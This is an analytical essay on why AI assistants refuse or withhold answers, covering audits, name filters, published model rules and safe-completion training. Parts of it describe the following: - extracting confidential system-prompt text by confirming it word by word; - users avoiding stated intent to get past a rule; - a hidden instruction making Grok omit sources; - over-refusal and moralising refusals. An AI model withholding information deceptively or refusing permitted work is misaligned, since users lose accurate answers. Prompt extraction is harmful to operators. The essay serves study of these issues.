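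Their monitoring gives better evidence about a change that OpenAI did announce. The company had said GPT-5 would refuse less, and the model's overall refusal rate was 1.2%, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. An audit can confirm an announced change fairly easily because it has to test only one prediction.

### Where outside evidence runs out

Auditors can seldom check their conclusions, because companies rarely publish what they trained a model to refuse. Tulu 3, an open model, is an exception. Its training examples are public and cover 36 kinds of request that it should decline. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for these from outside and reported finding 31, although their detailed breakdown adds up to 30. Directly asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28.

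The search found all the categories about harm, such as privacy and misinformation. Most of the categories it missed were defined by how the user made the request, such as sharing a dream as if the model were a person. An auditor working from a list of sensitive subjects would probably miss these too.

Asking directly worked much less well with a version of DeepSeek-R1, which didn't reveal the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that the fuller search found. So a model's own list of forbidden topics may be nearly complete or may omit the most interesting ones, and a user can't tell which from the list.

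Even a complete list of refusals would not show why a model refuses. Suppose a Chinese company trains its model not to help organise petitions in China. The company may be obeying an explicit order, guessing what a regulator would punish, or copying a competitor's policy. All three would produce the same refusals, so the refusals are no evidence for one over another, however many matched questions an auditor asks. The company's internal documents could reveal the reason, and in a few cases companies or governments have disclosed it.

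Refusals caused by training data are, in principle, easier to distinguish from those caused by a deliberate rule. Someone with access to a model before and after its safety training could see when the refusals began. Outsiders can sometimes do this with open-weight models, but not with most commercial assistants, which are released only in finished form.

It is also unclear how far an audit's results apply beyond the system tested. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud providers' optional filters and did not test chatbot apps, so people who use those apps may get more refusals, or different ones. The AI company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove political censorship, and found none left in its own tests. But Rager and colleagues found that the refusals came back in a compressed copy, which stores the same parameters less precisely.

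## Incidents and published rules that show why assistants decline

Outsiders can rarely check their guesses about why an assistant refused. One exception came in December 2024, when OpenAI partly explained why ChatGPT kept stopping mid-response at certain people's names.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that any request containing the name ended the chat. Zoeller (2024), in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, described replies that started normally and stopped mid-sentence.

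These symptoms already narrowed down the cause. According to ZME Science, ChatGPT discussed David de Rothschild, whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild, but crashed when it typed exactly "David Mayer". So it had information about him and could discuss him. Also, a model that declines usually finishes its sentences, whereas a separate filter scanning the text as it appears can cut it off anywhere.

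Other names had the same effect. 404 Media's reporter got the error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The AI Incident Database's *David Mayer* page also lists Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over false statements by ChatGPT. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority.

People tried to work out what the names had in common. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* collected some of the theories, and a news report in the AI Incident Database described tests of other theories using more names.

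| Possible explanation | What counted for or against it |
|---|---|
| David Mayer de Rothschild had asked OpenAI to remove him | He told The Guardian that he hadn't |
| A Chechen member of Islamic State had used the name as an alias | It wouldn't explain the law professors |
| The New York Times cited these people in its copyright suit against OpenAI | Other authors cited in the suit caused no error |
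| These people had accused OpenAI of defamation | Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, caused no error |
| These people had asked for privacy | Several were plausible candidates, but nobody produced a request |

The Walters test rules out a filter that blocked everyone who had sued. A weaker form of the defamation theory remained possible, because the filter could still have blocked some people who had complained.

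OpenAI then told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Mind Matters quotes a report by the journalist Devin Coldewey, in which OpenAI confirmed that this was an internal privacy tool and added that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. So the outsiders who suspected a filter were right, and those who suspected privacy were at least close. People who proposed elaborate theories about David Mayer were looking for a motive behind what OpenAI called a glitch. OpenAI's statements didn't establish why the other names caused errors, and Coldewey's suggestion that these people might have formally asked for restrictions remained an inference.

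ChatGPT would discuss nearly anyone, so a name that triggered an error was almost certainly on some kind of list. But the error was very little evidence of why the name was there, since a privacy request, a legal complaint and a clerical mistake would all have produced the same one. Readers knew that something was being withheld and could only speculate about the reason. If any of these people had asked for privacy, the block instead drew attention to them, as reporters typed their names into ChatGPT and published the results.

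A less conspicuous filter could have made ChatGPT reply as it does about people it has no information on. An obscure person would not have stood out among the millions of people who would get the same reply. But the reply would have been untrue, and it would have worked badly for Zittrain, because readers would expect ChatGPT to know about a Harvard professor who writes about the internet.

The filter matched the text of a name, so it affected everyone who shared that name. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* points out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. A website owner might also have stopped ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

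In February 2025, users made a similar discovery about an omission by xAI's Grok 3. When they asked who spread the most misinformation on X, its reasoning trace included a reference to an instruction to ignore sources that named Elon Musk or Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction, said an employee had added it without approval, and announced its removal. The trace identified the cause of an omission that could otherwise have had many explanations. As with David Mayer, though, the only evidence for how it happened is the company's own account.

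### What the developers' rules require

Developers also publish general rules about declining. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. The October 2025 version covers every kind of non-answer (OpenAI, 2025).

If a full answer would break a rule, the model should briefly explain why and then help as much as the rules allow. If the user states an illegal purpose, it should simply refuse. It should not preach in either case.

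The model should also be open about restrictions that change an answer. In one of the document's examples, a company has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should mention that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment counts as misleading the user, even though the figure is correct.

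The rules on omissions and vagueness are similarly strict. By default, the model must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, which the document calls lying by omission. It also must not avoid a topic merely because it is controversial. If someone asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, the model would break this rule by flatly refusing or by describing the square's cultural importance while leaving out the killings of 1989.

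The model should hedge when its uncertainty would or should affect what the user does. But if it is unsure of a detail that isn't essential, it should leave the detail out, according to the document. This is a sensible way to avoid errors, and it also means that a detail may be missing because the model was unsure of it, without the reader seeing that doubt.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude has much in common with these rules. Claude need not always give its reasons for declining, but it should be open that it is declining and must not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Users should be able to find out what Claude can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Claude should also avoid being deliberately vague, and may openly decline to answer instead.

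### When "I don't know" may be false

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more over how a model may keep secrets. Both let a business keep its instructions to the model confidential. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline to reveal which model a product is built on but must not deny being Claude. In an example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a business tells the model to call itself Fred and to say it doesn't know whether it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that it isn't sure. OpenAI's honesty rule is only a default that a business can override with an explicit instruction, although using the model to mislead people may break OpenAI's separate usage policies.

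The Model Spec also addresses refusals that give away a secret. Suppose OpenAI has given a model the strictly confidential instruction "Never use the word 'delve' in your responses." If a user asks whether its instructions include "delve", the model should refuse to answer. Because it would also refuse if the word weren't there, the refusal reveals nothing.

The user then asks whether the model recognises the text "Never use the word". A refusal would now confirm the guess, because the model would answer freely if the guess were wrong. According to the document, a determined user could repeat this for each possible next word and recover the whole instruction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, confirming eight words one at a time would take at most 400,000 guesses, compared with up to about 4 × 10³⁷ for guessing all eight at once.

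To prevent this, the model may pretend not to recognise the text. The document ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a good answer
2. a refusal
3. a lie of omission
4. a lie of commission, which is an outright false statement
5. revealing the confidential information

The same exception covers dangerous knowledge. If a user describes how to combine three chemicals and asks for confirmation that the result is a weapon, the approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any such application, because a refusal would be answer-dependent and could reveal the answer.

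OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use, and permits lying only to conceal information that a higher-ranking rule protects, not instructions that are merely assumed to be confidential. Still, the exception makes every "I'm not aware of that" on a dangerous subject slightly less reliable, because an honest reader can't tell whether the model lacks the information or is following the rule. Taking the reply as reassurance is especially risky, since a worried laboratory technician who asks whether a mixture is dangerous could phrase the question much as an attacker would.

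The confidentiality rules don't keep every instruction hidden, either. In another example, a business has told the model not to use "delve" but hasn't marked the instruction as confidential. If a user asks whether the model is allowed to use the word, it should answer no. A user who can't find out about an instruction by asking for it may therefore find out by asking what the model is allowed to do.

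### From a rule to an actual refusal

A published rule makes some explanations of a refusal more likely, but it can't prove that the rule caused the refusal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a public framework for model behaviour that is partly a target, and doesn't claim that OpenAI's models already meet it perfectly. The public version may also leave out details, and the rules change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list several updates, including a section added in August 2026 called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

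GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers regularly report how well their models follow the rules. For each rule, they would publish test results or explain why they hadn't tested it. Readers could use the results to estimate how often a model refuses when the rules tell it to answer.

A comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out that a company publishing its full rules today could start keeping the real ones secret next year without breaking any promise, unless it has also committed to keep publishing them. Until it makes that commitment, a rule's absence from the public document is weak evidence that no such rule exists.

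### Training for a safe answer

OpenAI changed what its refusals mean when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models had learned either to help fully or to refuse, largely according to what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could fail in an older model, o3. The model gave the current, battery and wire length needed to ignite a firework material from a distance when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although the user wanted the same information.

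With the newer method, called safe completion, the model's output matters more than the user's apparent intent. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, each reply earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a flat refusal earns little because it hardly helps. The best reply is the most helpful one that stays within the rules. If the user clearly states that he wants to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

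Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods in a pair of otherwise matched models. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's safety policy, judged replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT requests related to illegal behaviour.

| | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
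| Matched model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Part of that improvement may be because GPT-5 is a better model in general. In the matched pair, the new method made replies to these requests more helpful but no safer. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

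### Whether a partial answer hides what is missing

GPT-5's reply to the firework question is reassuring because readers can easily tell that it is incomplete. It opens by listing what it won't provide, including the currents, battery types and wire lengths, then suggests standards to consult and questions for the manufacturer.

But the reward doesn't guarantee such openness. A model can score well by giving clear reasons for a refusal or by giving a useful general answer. Suppose one reply outlines how car thieves work and mentions that it has left out the techniques, while another gives the same outline without mentioning the omission. If the grader rates both at 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, both earn 0.7, so training doesn't favour the open one. The Model Spec requires an explanation, but the reviewers judged safety, helpfulness and the balance between them, not whether they could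 tell what was missing. In an earlier experiment by Zheng and colleagues, users preferred deliberately vague partial answers to refusals, so a grader that imitates users' preferences might even favour the less open reply.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the refusal explicit while adding an explanation and safer alternatives. The response would read less smoothly than a partial answer, but readers would know they hadn't received everything they asked for.

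Safe completion may also make a model's caution more revealing. If the model responds to the danger of the answer rather than how the request sounds, how much it withholds can depend on the answer, as with the database auditors that looked at the data before deciding whether to refuse. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

### What a refusal implies about the person who asked

A refusal can also contain a judgement of the user. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* classified the reasons that 16 models gave when declining harmful requests. The models declined in 77% of 3,200 replies, and these are the reasons they gave:

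| Reason for declining | Share of refusals | Where it places the responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% | The user |
| None | 23% | Nowhere |
| The model's rules or policies forbid it | 6% | The developer |
| The model isn't able to do it | 1% | The model |

The small share for rules is striking because developers have written policies on many of these subjects. A user who gets a moral explanation may never learn that a company rule was also involved. The difference matters most when the model has misunderstood a harmless request, because calling the request harmful accuses the user of something, while saying "my rules don't allow this" leaves open the possibility of a mistake. The study cites Zappavigna (2026) for the point that moralising refusals present the request itself as improper.

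The style of refusals has changed quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4% or fewer. OpenAI's models have also become more likely to pass judgement on the request. This doesn't necessarily break the Model Spec's rule against preaching, because some of the Spec's approved refusals mention that a request would be harmful or discriminatory.

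A sympathetic refusal can also imply a judgement of the user. One model refused to explain how to paralyse somebody with a knife and urged the user to see a mental health professional if he had thoughts of harming others. The advice sounds kind, but it implies that he may be ill or dangerous. Models showed more sympathy on suicide and self-harm than on other subjects, yet about 40% of their refusals on these two subjects still presented the request as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people who are suicidal or self-harming.

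These figures describe the wording of refusals and don't measure its effect on people. Another model did most of the classifying, and it agreed well with human coders about the reasons for refusal but less well about subtler features, such as suggestions that imply the user should have asked for something better. All the requests came from collections of harmful prompts, so moral reasons for refusing were often fair, and the study can't show how often models accuse innocent users.

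### How much a reason can safely reveal

Published rules are most useful to people who would otherwise read too much into a refusal. If a user knows that ChatGPT should refuse every question about whether its instructions contain a given word, a refusal gives her no reason to think she has found a secret. If she didn't know the rule, she might reasonably assume that ChatGPT would have answered "no" if the word weren't there.

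The same rules help people who want to get around them. Under the Model Spec, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb if the user only asks for it, but not if the user mentions wanting to build one. Anyone who reads the example learns not to mention that. Publishing it does no harm, because the formula for a sphere is in every school textbook, but a similar example about a pathogen might be worth keeping private. OpenAI notes that its detailed policies on dangerous information can contain dangerous information, which is one reason not to publish everything.

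A stated reason for refusing is safest when it would be the same whatever the true answer was. GPT-5's refusal to help ignite the firework material was quite specific, but every item it declined to provide was already in the user's request. Explaining that one of the user's proposed values was dangerously close to correct would have revealed far more.
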